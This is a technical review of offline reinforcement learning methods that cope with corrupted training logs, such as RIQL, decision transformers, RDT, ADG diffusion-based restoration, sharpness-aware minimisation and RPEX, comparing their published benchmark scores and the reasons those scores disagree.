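Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this with labels hidden from the learner. They repeatedly drew 500 batches, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted rows, and counted how often the corrupted half had the higher average entropy. The proportion fluctuated but tended to rise during training. Corrupted rows also tended to have higher entropy when TRACER didn't use the entropy weights, so the weighting alone doesn't create the difference.

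Distinguishing corrupted from clean data is much easier with averages than with single rows. Suppose the entropies of clean and corrupted rows are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the mean for corrupted rows is half a standard deviation higher. The average of 32 corrupted rows would exceed the average of 32 clean ones about 98% of the time, but a single corrupted row would exceed a single clean one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the published test compares averages, it can't distinguish a good detector of bad rows from a weak one.

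The theory behind UWMSG gives a more basic reason to doubt that uncertainty can detect corrupted rewards. In Ye and colleagues' linear calculation, the variance at a row depends on the states and actions in the dataset but not on the targets, so changing a reward from 3 to −30 leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The penalty in Ghasemipour and colleagues' formula for very wide networks also contains no rewards. False next states can affect that penalty, because each network evaluates them when it computes its target.

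In ordinary linear regression, statisticians call the square of this uncertainty "leverage". A row with high leverage has few similar rows and pulls the fitted function towards itself, so its error after fitting is small whether its target is correct or corrupted.

| Row | Disagreement | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common and clean | Low | Small |
| Common and false | Low | Large |
| Isolated and clean | High | Small |
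| Isolated and false | High | Small |

Huber loss limits the influence of common false rows, which have large errors. Uncertainty weights limit the influence of both kinds of isolated row, because the weights don't distinguish between the two. This is enough for the theoretical cap, which only requires that no row has too much influence. Huber loss and uncertainty weights limit different rows, which suggests that they work better together, as they do in RIQL and TRACER.

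Real networks don't follow the linear formula exactly. Yang and colleagues measured larger disagreement on corrupted data than on clean data, and UWMSG helped most with corrupted rewards, which in theory should leave the disagreement unchanged. Networks with different initial parameters may fit an extreme target at different speeds, so their estimates differ for much of the training. Alternatively, UWMSG's weights may help by limiting the influence of isolated rows, without detecting corruption.

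Giving isolated rows less weight protects against corruption, but it can also suppress the rare clean rows that a policy most needs to learn from. In a medium-replay log, the best behaviour comes from late in the original training and may have few similar rows. In AntMaze, only steps at the goal earn a reward. The suppression can also reinforce itself, because networks that fit a row less closely may go on disagreeing about it, which keeps its weight low.

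Consistent errors cause the opposite problem. If a drifting sensor shifts thousands of similar states by the same amount, the networks learn the same regular pattern and make similar predictions. An attacker who alters many similar rows in the same direction can also cause the ensemble to make wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

Like the Huber loss, return entropy can be misleading in environments with real randomness. If a treatment cures some patients and harms others, its return distribution is wide even when every record is correct. TRACER would then give those records less weight in its reconstruction losses.

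## Are decision transformers more robust?

RIQL, UWMSG and TRACER are designed to keep corrupted data from distorting a value function. A decision transformer has no value function, so an error in one Q target can't spread to the targets of earlier steps. In the published tests, decision transformers do better than value-learning methods when states are corrupted, and often when the dataset is small. On full datasets with corrupted actions or rewards, RIQL usually does better.

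### Where the errors enter

Xu and colleagues train a decision transformer on stretches of K = 20 consecutive steps. The network turns each return-to-go R, state s and action a into a vector called an embedding, adds a code for the time step, and predicts each action from the entries before it. The loss is

(1/K) · Σₜ ‖π(earlier steps in the stretch, Rₜ, sₜ) − aₜ‖²

A decision transformer uses an altered state to predict the action taken in that state and up to 19 later actions. These actions, which serve as the training labels, remain correct, and the neighbouring states can partly make up for the error. An altered action does more direct harm because the network is trained to reproduce it and then takes it as input when predicting later actions. Altered rewards affect the network only through the returns-to-go.

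The labels and returns-to-go come from the log rather than the network's current estimates, so an error in them stays the same size throughout training.

Reward noise also matters less when rewards are summed over many steps. With random reward corruption at c = 0.3, a logged Hopper reward averages 2.1 instead of 3, with a standard deviation of 9.6. With 1,000 steps left, the true return-to-go is 3,000, while the logged one averages about 2,100 with a standard deviation of about 300. With 100 steps left, the true value is 300, and the logged one averages 210 with a standard deviation of 96. Good and bad episodes therefore remain fairly easy to distinguish, except near the end.

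But the corruption does shrink the best logged returns to about 70% of their true size. Users set the target return at test time according to what a good policy can really earn, so the network has to extrapolate further. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) set the target at 3,600 on Hopper. The mismatch between target and logged returns seems to do little harm there. The decision transformer scored 78.0 with random rewards in Yang and colleagues' tests, compared with the 82.7 that Chen and colleagues had reported on clean data.

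AntMaze is a much harder case. Redrawing 20% of the rewards over 1,000 steps adds noise with a standard deviation of about 245 to a true sum of at most 1, so the return-to-go carries almost no information. But the decision transformer also scored zero there when only the actions were corrupted, so reward noise can't be the only reason it fails.

### Small logs

Xu and colleagues, who developed the robust decision transformer (RDT), tested random corruption in 27 settings across their nine small logs. These are the averages by task group, recomputed from the published scores.

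| Tasks | Behaviour cloning | CQL | UWMSG | RIQL | Decision transformer | RDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locomotion, 10% of the log | 9.1 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 21.2 | 28.0 |
| Kitchen, full log | 25.3 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 33.6 | 47.3 |
| Adroit, 1% of the log | 58.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 38.9 | 80.6 | 98.2 |
| All 27 settings | 31.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 29.3 | 45.1 | 57.8 |

The unmodified decision transformer leads RIQL by 16 points overall, and about 14 of those come from Adroit. Each Adroit log contains 50 expert demonstrations, and even plain cloning beats RIQL there by 20 points. RIQL is slightly ahead on Kitchen. The overall average therefore reflects the ability to learn from a few good demonstrations as much as robustness to corruption.

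A small log alone isn't enough to give the decision transformer an advantage. Xu and colleagues also took 2% of the medium and expert locomotion logs, about 20,000 transitions each, and corrupted them in the same way. On the medium data, RIQL and the decision transformer averaged nearly the same, 35.1 and 34.8. On the expert data, the decision transformer averaged 32.3 and RIQL 27.6. RDT scored highest on both, with 42.0 on medium and 44.1 on expert.

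As the medium-replay logs grow, RIQL catches up. With all of the locomotion data, the two methods are close on average but differ by component:

| Algorithm | s corrupted | a corrupted | r corrupted | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 25.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| CQL | 30.6 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 |
| RIQL | 22.7 | 57.8 | 60.4 | 47.0 |
| Decision transformer | 42.1 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 48.9 |
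| RDT | 46.9 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 53.3 |

The decision transformer's small lead comes entirely from its results with corrupted states. With corrupted actions or rewards, RIQL scores higher than both the decision transformer and RDT.

### History, model size and the return

Yang and colleagues attribute the decision transformer's tolerance of corrupted states to its use of history. Xu and colleagues tested this by changing the length of the input sequence, the number of transformer blocks and the use of the return-to-go.

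More blocks helped on both locomotion and Kitchen. Kitchen benefited from a longer history and depended less on the return-to-go, while locomotion showed the opposite pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that Kitchen's sparse rewards make the return-to-go less informative, so the network has to rely more on past steps.

This doesn't fit the history explanation very well, because Yang and colleagues offered that explanation for locomotion, the group of tasks where a long history mattered less. A larger model, or one given information about which episodes went well, would probably also do better on clean data. The ablation therefore shows what helps a decision transformer perform on a corrupted log, which may differ from what makes it lose less performance than other methods.

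Xu and colleagues also gave RIQL and UWMSG the same transformer as their policy network, while leaving their value networks unchanged. RIQL improved considerably, especially on Adroit, but stayed behind RDT. So part of the gap between RIQL and the sequence models comes from the policy network and the history it takes as input. UWMSG didn't improve, probably because its policy network learns from useless value estimates, which a better network can't do much to overcome.

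### The robust decision transformer

RDT predicts rewards as well as actions and makes three changes to the standard training procedure. Predicting rewards gives the network a second training signal when actions are wrong. Xu and colleagues chose rewards instead of returns-to-go because returns-to-go also depend on future actions. Reward prediction alone improved performance with corrupted states and actions but reduced it with corrupted rewards, where it trains the network on false labels.

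**Embedding dropout** is meant to stop the network from relying too heavily on any one feature of a corrupted input. For a state at time t, the network uses

h = m ⊙ (φₛ(s) + φₜ(t))

where φₛ(s) is the state's embedding, φₜ(t) is the time code, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The mask m is a random vector of zeros and ones, with each entry zero with probability p. The same rule applies to actions and returns-to-go. Xu and colleagues use p = 0.1 or 0.2 and find that 0.5 or more can hurt.

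DeFog, an earlier variant designed for missing observations, drops whole states instead. It averaged 38.1 on the small logs, below the standard decision transformer. Xu and colleagues argue that corrupted sequences contain less redundant information, so removing whole entries loses too much.

**Gaussian weighting** reduces the influence of labels that the network predicts badly. If δ is the distance between the predicted and logged action, the squared error gets the weight

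w = exp(−β · δ²)

and the reward loss uses the same formula with its own β. Training treats w as a constant when it computes the gradient, so a label's pull on the network is proportional to δ · exp(−βδ²). With β = 1, errors of 0.5, 1 and 2 have pulls of 0.39, 0.37 and 0.04. Under ordinary squared error the pulls would be 0.5, 1 and 2. The Huber loss in RIQL would only cap the pull of a large error, while the Gaussian weight makes it almost vanish.

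This works if bad labels are harder to predict than good ones. Xu and colleagues' loss curves support the assumption for random action noise, but a correct action can also have a large error if it is rare. The right β also varies a lot between tasks. Xu and colleagues used 1 for locomotion and 30 for Kitchen, where an error of 0.5 reduces the weight to about 0.0006.

**Iterative correction** changes the log itself. During training, the program tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the prediction errors and computes a score for each entry:

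z = (δ − μ) / σ

From epoch 50 of 100 (an epoch is 1,000 training steps), the method permanently replaces actions that have unusually high scores with the network's predictions. It does the same for rewards and then recalculates the returns-to-go. In a test with corrupted actions, 80 to 90% of the entries it flagged at epoch 50 were corrupted. The correction starts late because precision was low early in training.

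Precision doesn't measure how many bad entries the rule misses, and the threshold makes this hard to guess. Xu and colleagues flag an entry when z > ζ · σ, with ζ set to 5 or 6, whereas the usual rule would be z > ζ. With ζ at 6, the usual rule could flag at most 1 in 37 entries, because no distribution can have more of its values six standard deviations above the mean. That is less than a tenth of the bad entries when 30% of all entries are wrong. Xu and colleagues report that the error in the corrected actions falls almost to zero, so the extra σ is probably intentional. It lowers the threshold whenever σ is below 1.

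The correction also requires knowing which part of the data is corrupted. Xu and colleagues correct actions only in tests with corrupted actions, and rewards only in tests with corrupted rewards. However, they choose settings for whole task groups instead of single datasets, so RDT has less opportunity than RIQL to benefit from tuning to each dataset.

RDT leaves states uncorrected because they are much harder to predict. A Kitchen state has 60 numbers, compared with nine for an action, and predicting the next state means learning how the environment works from partly corrupted data. When Xu and colleagues added state prediction to a decision transformer, performance fell on Kitchen and Adroit. Using the predictions to replace suspect states also made the policy worse.

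RDT's gains on the small logs fit this design. With random corruption, it improves on the standard decision transformer by 7.6 points for states, 17.8 for actions and 12.6 for rewards. With adversarial action corruption, it scores 45.3, against 22.1 for the standard version. Each of the three changes helped when Xu and colleagues added it alone, and Gaussian weighting generally helped most, but none matched the full method. RDT takes 1.28 hours to train on Walker2d, against 1.22 for the standard version and 4.14 for RIQL at 1,000 epochs.

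RDT's advantage over the decision transformer is less certain when several components are corrupted at once. Xu and colleagues report that RDT scored about twice as high on Kitchen and Adroit under mixed adversarial corruption. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, tested adversarial corruption of the same three components on 12 tasks, and the decision transformer averaged 47.8 to RDT's 41.7. About two-thirds of that gap comes from one Adroit task, where the decision transformer scored 54.5 and RDT scored 4.7. The two methods tied on Kitchen.

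The two papers share authors, so a difference between laboratories is unlikely to explain their different results. How they chose the corrupted steps may matter. Liu and colleagues describe altering the state, action and reward of the same steps, which leaves 70% of steps untouched at c = 0.3. Choosing steps separately for each component would leave only 34% untouched. But it isn't obvious why this would hurt RDT in particular, and Liu and colleagues also found RDT well ahead with random corruption, by 51.8 to 32.7.

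### Why the RIQL and RDT papers disagree

In the paper that introduced RIQL, Yang and colleagues report an average of 60.0 for RIQL and 46.0 for the decision transformer under random corruption. In the RDT paper, the decision transformer is slightly ahead. Both use the full medium-replay logs with the same nominal noise. The scores by component show where the results differ:

| Corrupted component | Decision transformer, Yang and colleagues | Decision transformer, Xu and colleagues | RIQL, Yang and colleagues | RIQL, Xu and colleagues |
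| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | 51.1 | 42.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 |
| Action | 20.7 | 52.4 | 72.7 | 57.8 |
| Reward | 60.9 | 52.3 | 70.5 | 60.4 |

The largest disagreement is over how well the decision transformer handles corrupted actions. Yang and colleagues report scores of 10.3 on Walker2d and 15.5 on Hopper, while Xu and colleagues report 59.0 and 63.2. Their HalfCheetah scores are close, at 36.3 and 35.1.

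The low scores seem specific to Yang and colleagues' decision transformer runs, and the corrupted data are unlikely to be the cause. Behaviour cloning also learns directly from the altered actions, and its scores in the two papers differ by no more than two points on any robot. Storage format makes no difference to action corruption. Xu and colleagues' decision transformer scored 22.2 on Walker2d and 32.1 on Hopper with a tenth of the trajectories, twice what Yang and colleagues found with all of them. Liu and colleagues report 51.0 and 53.0 with states and rewards corrupted as well.

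State normalisation, which Xu and colleagues applied, is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because it should matter most when states are corrupted, and Yang and colleagues' version did better there. Network size or sequence length could contribute, but a weaker network would be unlikely to fail only when actions are corrupted.

A difference in training length fits the results better. Xu and colleagues trained their decision transformer for 100 epochs, while Yang and colleagues describe training RIQL and their baselines for 3,000. If those baselines included the decision transformer, it trained for 30 times as many steps and had far more opportunity to memorise false actions. Xu and colleagues' loss curves show that a standard decision transformer overfits to corrupted actions. When only states or rewards are corrupted, the actions it learns to predict are still correct, so longer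 training should do less harm. In those tests, Yang and colleagues' version scored about nine points higher. HalfCheetah could be an exception because a bad action can't end the episode. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

RIQL probably had the opposite problem, too little training, as Xu and colleagues suggest. On Hopper with noisy actions, it scored 59.6 after 1,000 epochs in their runs, 75.9 after two million steps (equivalent to 2,000 epochs) in He and colleagues' runs, and 90.6 after 3,000 epochs in Yang and colleagues' runs. The scores rise with training, as expected, though three results from different groups don't make a learning curve. Finer tuning in RIQL's own paper may also have raised Yang and colleagues' score.

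Storage format can affect only the results for corrupted states. Xu and colleagues attribute RIQL's low score to it, but the results for other algorithms don't support this explanation as a general rule. The first two columns below come from Yang and colleagues, who stored s and s' separately, and the last from Liu and colleagues, who stored each state once.

| Algorithm | Only s altered | Only s' altered | Shared state altered |
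| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CQL | 23.7 | 9.9 | 37.1 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 18.6 | 28.1 |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 57.6 | 22.7 |

Altering a shared state does not always do the combined damage of both attacks, since only RIQL scores lowest in the last column. CQL has its best score there, and IQL scores about 10 points higher than when only s' is wrong.

One possible reason is that a shared state also starts the next transition, so the algorithm trains its value estimate at the altered state, using a reward and outcome that really followed. When only the separate copy of s' is altered, no transition starts from it and the network has to extrapolate. Storing data as trajectories may therefore remove part of the problem that RIQL's Huber loss was designed to solve. Differences in training and tuning could also explain some of the pattern.

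Yang and colleagues also put the decision transformer at a disadvantage by counting its state score twice in their average, once for states and once for next states, because a trajectory doesn't store the two separately. But if only the s' column of a transition log is wrong, the decision transformer could train on clean sequences built from the intact s column. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 65.2 for the decision transformer on the clean medium-replay logs.

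Using that figure for next states and Xu and colleagues' score for actions would raise the decision transformer's average from 46.0 to 57.4, close to RIQL's 60.0. This rough calculation combines three sets of runs, but it suggests that most of the 14-point gap comes from how the comparison was done.

### Sparse rewards and bad behaviour

Bhargava and colleagues compared decision transformers, CQL and behaviour cloning on logs without false states or actions. Their experiments help separate the effects of corruption from each method's usual strengths.

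In one test, all of an episode's reward was moved to its last step, with the states and actions unchanged. CQL's average score across nine locomotion datasets fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while the decision transformer's hardly changed (77.5 to 76.6). CQL has to pass the final reward back through hundreds of Q targets, but the decision transformer receives the total as its return-to-go at every step. This difference matters for datasets in which someone grades only the finished attempt.

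They also doubled the size of several logs by adding data from random behaviour. CQL and the decision transformer both lost less than 10% of their performance on average, and cloning lost the most. CQL's results varied widely, falling almost to zero on one robot-arm task and nearly doubling on another. As in Houssaini and colleagues' experiment with random actions, the added records accurately described what happened.

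One finding seems to contradict the small-log results. When Bhargava and colleagues kept only the best episodes, CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data, while the decision transformer needed about 20%. Xu and colleagues kept random episodes and then corrupted them, and CQL almost always failed on Hopper and Walker2d. CQL can evidently learn from a small log if the behaviour is good and the entries are correct, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two conditions.

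Decision transformers are also known to do poorly when outcomes depend on luck. A high return-to-go may reflect luck instead of a good decision, and a network trained on it will copy the actions from that episode. Random reward errors work in the same way. In a Hopper episode of average length (197 steps), they change the total reward by about 135 in either direction, which is small compared with a good return of 3,000. The same noise could make the return-to-go misleading in tasks with short episodes, or where good and bad behaviour earn similar amounts.

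Omori and colleagues question whether the transformer is necessary. Like Chen and colleagues, they cloned only the top tenth of the data by return, using a small ordinary network. When all the reward came at the end of the episode, this filtered cloning averaged 78.2 on the nine locomotion logs, compared with 75.4 for the decision transformer, and scored higher on seven of them. It used about half as many parameters and trained about three times as fast. Omori and colleagues argue that, with sparse rewards, the network uses the return-to-go mostly to identify which episodes to copy, which a filter can also do.

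Neither Yang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues use filtered cloning as a baseline. It might do well with random reward noise, which mostly preserves the ranking of long episodes. But it would have only a tenth of the data for averaging out false actions, and it would lack the history that may help with false states. Testing it would show how much of the decision transformer's tolerance comes from choosing good episodes and how much from reading sequences.

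Reading sequences also makes decision transformers vulnerable to missing data. Liu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the states in their logs, then deleted exactly the samples they had corrupted. CQL, IQL and RIQL could still learn from the remaining transitions, although they didn't fully recover their clean scores, especially with little data. The decision transformer and RDT failed because the deletions had broken up the trajectories, even though the remaining data were correct. Deleting the corrupted states harmed these two methods more than leaving them in.

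## Can the data be restored, or the training procedure changed, to undo the damage?

Deleting bad states breaks up the trajectories that a decision transformer needs. ADG (ambient diffusion-guided dataset recovery), a method from Liu and colleagues, keeps the trajectories whole by rebuilding the states. It runs before policy training starts, so it works with any offline algorithm. Two other recent methods leave the dataset unchanged. One changes the optimiser that trains IQL's value network, and the other continues training on new data from the environment. Corrupted states are the most useful test for all three methods, because RIQL does little about them.

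### Restoring the log with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise, and is best known from image generators. During training, the program takes an example x and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

xᵏ = √ᾱₖ · x + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε

In ADG, the noise level k runs from 1 to 100. As k rises, ᾱₖ falls, so less of x remains. The network learns to predict ε from xᵏ and k.

This works well if the examples are clean. If 30% of the logged states are wrong, a network that trains at low noise levels learns to reproduce the wrong states too. At high noise levels, the added noise is much larger than the corruption, so clean and corrupted states look nearly the same. Liu and colleagues therefore train a detector only at levels 30 and above. They adapt the loss from "ambient" diffusion, which Giannis Daras and colleagues developed in 2024 for data where every example is equally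 noisy.

Liu and colleagues prove that enough added noise makes the two distributions as similar as one likes. For D numbers and Gaussian corruption with standard deviation ι, the divergence between them is at most

(D/2) · (ln f + 1/f − 1), where f = 1 + ι²ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)

The benchmark's noise has ι ≈ 0.58. For an 11-number Hopper state, the bound is 3.5 when ᾱ = 0.9, 0.21 when ᾱ = 0.5 and 0.004 when ᾱ = 0.1. But adding noise also weakens the detection signal, which is proportional to ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ) and falls from 9 to 1 to 0.11 over the same three values. The theorem doesn't show that any noise level gives both a small enough bound and a strong enough signal, and it assumes that similar distributions are enough for training to succeed. The choice of level 30 comes from experiments on two tasks, where the detector missed fewer corrupted states at that level than at 15 or 50.

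The full procedure has three steps:

1. The detector reads a window of 11 consecutive steps and predicts how much noise the middle one contains. The program rescales these predictions to between 0 and 1 over the whole log and flags every step above 0.20.
2. A second diffusion model, the denoiser, trains at all noise levels, but its loss skips the flagged steps. Without this mask it would have little to learn from, since only 2% of windows (0.7¹¹) contain no bad state at c = 0.3.
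3. The denoiser rebuilds each flagged step from its window, and the program writes the result into the log. All other steps stay as they were.

The window probably explains why ADG can reconstruct states when RDT's correction could not. RDT predicts a state only from earlier steps, while ADG also uses the five steps that follow and the damaged state itself. When Liu and colleagues shortened the window to a single step, detection and reconstruction became much worse. Three steps on each side gave nearly the full benefit.

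Because its window is short, ADG would probably also miss a slowly drifting sensor, which produces no jump between steps. If corruption shows up only as jumps, a much simpler method might be enough, such as replacing outliers with the average of their neighbours. Liu and colleagues don't compare ADG with a method like this.

### What restoration gains

Liu and colleagues tested ADG on 12 tasks: the three full locomotion logs and the nine small logs from the RDT experiments. The table shows average scores on the corrupted and restored logs, at c = 0.3 and ε = 1. "All three" means states, actions and rewards are corrupted.

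| Algorithm | States, random | States, adversarial | All three, random | All three, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
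| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Restoring the data raises all 20 averages. The standard algorithms then nearly match or outperform their robust variants, so building robustness into the algorithm seems to matter less once the data is restored. The exception is random corruption of all three components, where a decision transformer on restored data (41.0) still does worse than RDT on corrupted data (51.8). Most of that gap comes from Adroit.

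Restoration can't make up for a shortage of data. With 10% of the locomotion data and random noise in the states, it raises IQL's score only from 10.1 to 15.8 and RIQL's from 9.7 to 11.4.

The "all three" results may overstate ADG's performance, because the same steps are corrupted in all three components, so each bad step has several errors that could make it easier to detect. If the corrupted steps were sampled at random separately for each component, ADG would replace all three entries even where only one was wrong.

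Liu and colleagues also checked whether detection alone would be enough for IQL and RIQL, which don't need whole trajectories. Deleting the flagged steps didn't consistently help. Even when they used the true labels to delete every bad step the detector had missed, training on the restored log gave better results, probably in part because deleting 30% of states removes about half the transitions a value-learning method can use.

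In another test, 30% of the actions were set to zero. The average score on the three robots fell from 60.2 to 8.3, and ADG raised it to 36.5. An action made up entirely of zeros is easy to find without a diffusion model, so this result is better evidence of how well ADG reconstructs actions than of how well it detects corrupted ones.

ADG takes fairly little compute. On Walker2d it took 0.78 hours, which adds 20% to IQL's training time and 64% to the decision transformer's, and the restored log can be used to train any number of algorithms. ADG needs a log in its original order, and the user has to decide whether to model states alone or whole steps. It uses the same threshold, 0.20, for every task, which makes it easier to use than RIQL, which has separate settings for each robot and corruption type. However, Liu and colleagues compared thresholds by measuring the error against the true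 Walker2d data, which a user with a corrupted log wouldn't have.

### Changing the optimiser

Le Xu and Jiayu Chen take a different approach in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They suggest that corruption creates sharp minima in the value function's loss, where a small change in the network's parameters raises the loss steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flatter ones. For parameters θ and loss L, each update has two steps:

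1. Compute the gradient and move a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss most: θ' = θ + ρ · ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at θ', and use it to update the original θ.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximately minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the network's parameters θ. Suppose two minima both have zero loss, but their curvatures are 1 and 100. With ρ = 0.1, the highest nearby loss (half the curvature times ρ²) is 0.005 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so SAM favours the first.

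Xu and Chen used SAM only for the V-network and trained the Q-networks and policy with the usual optimiser. They corrupted 30% of the medium-replay logs and ran three seeds per setting. Their mixed corruption covered states, actions and rewards, but left out next-state corruption, which IQL handles worst. The table shows averages over the three robots, without and with SAM.

| Corruption | IQL | RIQL |
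| --- | --- | --- |
| States, random | 34.7 → 46.1 | 33.5 → 39.3 |
| Mixed, random | 34.2 → 42.7 | 34.4 → 39.7 |
| States, adversarial | 31.1 → 43.8 | 43.2 → 50.4 |
| Mixed, adversarial | 13.8 → 28.2 | 33.2 → 29.7 |

SAM improves IQL in all 12 settings. With random state noise, it adds 11 points, about twice what RIQL's three modifications added in the original comparison. But nearly half of the total gain under adversarial corruption comes from one Hopper setting, where IQL's score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a spread of 27.9.

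Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent for RIQL as well, but their tables show RIQL getting worse in four of its 12 settings. They also chose ρ, from 0.1 to 1.0, separately for each algorithm, robot and type of attack. When they averaged over four smaller values of ρ on HalfCheetah with random state noise, RIQL gained only three points.

SAM needs a second forward and backward pass, but only for one small network, so the extra computation should be modest. In principle, it doesn't need most of the data to be clean. It also doesn't need an ordered log or access to the environment, although choosing ρ by test score does require a simulator.

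### Does corruption create sharp minima?

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the scores. Xu and Chen support the explanation with two plots for HalfCheetah with random state noise, in which IQL with SAM has a smoother reward surface than IQL alone. The plots follow the method in *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022), where a reward surface shows how the expected return changes with the policy network's parameters. But the hypothesis is about the value network's loss. Neither plot includes a model trained on clean data, so they also can't show whether corruption made anything sharper.

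Plots of this kind can also miss sharp changes because they vary the parameters in two random directions. Sullivan and colleagues found that returns often change much faster along the policy gradient, sometimes with sudden drops that don't appear along random directions.

SAM lowered RIQL's average score from 26.0 to 23.0 when Xu and Chen applied it to the Q-networks, and to 22.9 when they applied it to the policy. The Q-networks train on the same corrupted states, so they should have benefited too if sharp minima were the main problem. SAM might simply help IQL's V-network train better on any data. When Xu and Chen varied the corruption rate and scale on HalfCheetah, SAM helped at every level, but they didn't include an uncorrupted dataset.

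Research on image classifiers also casts doubt on flatness as the cause. SAM's original paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret et al., 2020), reports 77.9% accuracy on clean test images after 80% of the training labels were randomly changed. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024), Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan note that accuracy under label noise peaks in the middle of training, long before the network reaches any minimum. They recovered much of SAM's benefit by penalising large weights and activations near the network's output. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) instead attributes the robustness to SAM reducing the influence of mislabelled examples.

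Baek and colleagues studied a version of SAM that computes a separate shift θ' for each example. They note that a single shift for the whole batch, as Xu and Chen use, helps in practice only if the batch is small. Xu and Chen's test shows no clear trend with batch size. RIQL with SAM scored 34.2 with batches of 64 and 33.7 with batches of 256, and became unstable with batches of eight or fewer. The results from image classification also may not carry over, because corrupted states are errors in the network's input, not its labels.

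In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) give a theoretical link between a flat reward surface and tolerance of disturbed actions. But they apply SAM to the policy, train online and study changes to the environment, so their result doesn't explain why a flatter V-network would help with a corrupted log.

### Continuing to learn online

He and colleagues train IQL or RIQL offline on a log with one component corrupted at c = 0.3, then continue training online for a million steps while corrupting the same component in half of the new transitions. They corrupt transitions only when storing them, so the agent still sees the true state when it acts.

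Continued training can make the damage worse, because the agent now explores by sampling from the heavy-tailed policy that corruption produces. He et al. illustrate this in a small maze with eight possible moves, where an IQL policy trained on corrupted states took long detours to the goal.

Their method, RPEX, modifies an earlier one called policy expansion (PEX). PEX freezes the offline policy and trains a second policy alongside it. Each policy i proposes an action aᵢ, and the program picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, aᵢ)/α). RPEX adds a term to this weight:

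κ · (Q(s, aᵢ) − V(s)) / πᵢ(aᵢ|s)

with the fraction clipped to between −10,000 and 100. If an action looks worse than average and the policy that proposed it rarely does so, the term is strongly negative. He and colleagues reason that such actions are likely to be products of the corruption.

The paper is inconsistent about where this term belongs. The derivation puts it inside the exponential, but the final formula adds it outside, where it can make the weight negative, so the result is no longer a valid probability. The term works as intended inside the exponential. For example, if both proposals have a Q of 0.2 below V and their probability densities are 0.01 and 1, PEX picks each half the time. With κ = 0.1, RPEX multiplies their weights by e⁻² and e^(−0.02) respectively, and picks the less likely one about 12% of the time.

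The table shows averages over the three robots for policies that start from RIQL.

| Corrupted component | Before online training | RIQL continued | PEX | RPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Action | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Reward | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next state | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |

With corrupted actions or rewards, RPEX gains 25 to 35 points. With corrupted states, a million steps of new experience leave its policy about where it started, while the other two methods get much worse. The new weighting may not be the reason for this difference, because He and colleagues also changed how they trained RPEX's policy under state corruption but kept the usual method for the PEX baseline. On two large AntMaze tasks with milder state corruption, RPEX improved from an average of 25.0 to 36.0.

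RPEX's settings also depend on which part of the data is corrupted. It makes four updates per new step when actions are corrupted and one otherwise, so a user needs to know the type of corruption.

The main drawback is that the method needs access to the environment. Computation per epoch is about two-thirds higher than when continuing RIQL alone, but a million new steps is roughly two and a half times the size of the whole Hopper log. He and colleagues found that discarding the old log during online training made little difference, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the new data. They don't report results for an agent trained from scratch on the same corrupted stream, so it is unclear how much the offline training still contributes.

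Where possible, it makes sense to repair the fault before collecting new data. After offline training on Walker2d with corrupted next states, PEX scored 94.8 and RPEX 98.9 when the new data was clean. When 30% of the new data was corrupted at ε = 2, PEX scored 37.6 and RPEX 77.8.

### How much of the loss from corrupted states comes back?

All three methods have results for random state noise on the full medium-replay logs. These are averages over the three robots, before and after each remedy:

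| Remedy | IQL | RIQL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADG | 28.1 → 43.0 | 22.7 → 44.5 |
| SAM | 34.7 → 46.1 | 33.5 → 39.3 |
| RPEX, after online training | 35.3 → 40.7 | 43.4 → 42.0 |

The starting points differ partly because Liu and colleagues use trajectory storage. Even so, no remedy brings IQL above 46.1, while the clean scores that Houssaini and colleagues list for it average 71. The decision transformer gets closer to its clean score, with ADG raising it from 42.1 to 58.0, against the 65.2 that Bhargava and colleagues report on clean logs. If the two sets of runs are comparable, ADG recovers about two-thirds of the loss.

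ADG changes the data and SAM changes the optimiser, so a user could easily apply both, but neither paper tests the combination. The gains might not add up. Under random state noise, IQL with SAM scores 46.1, but adding RIQL's modifications lowers the score to 39.3.

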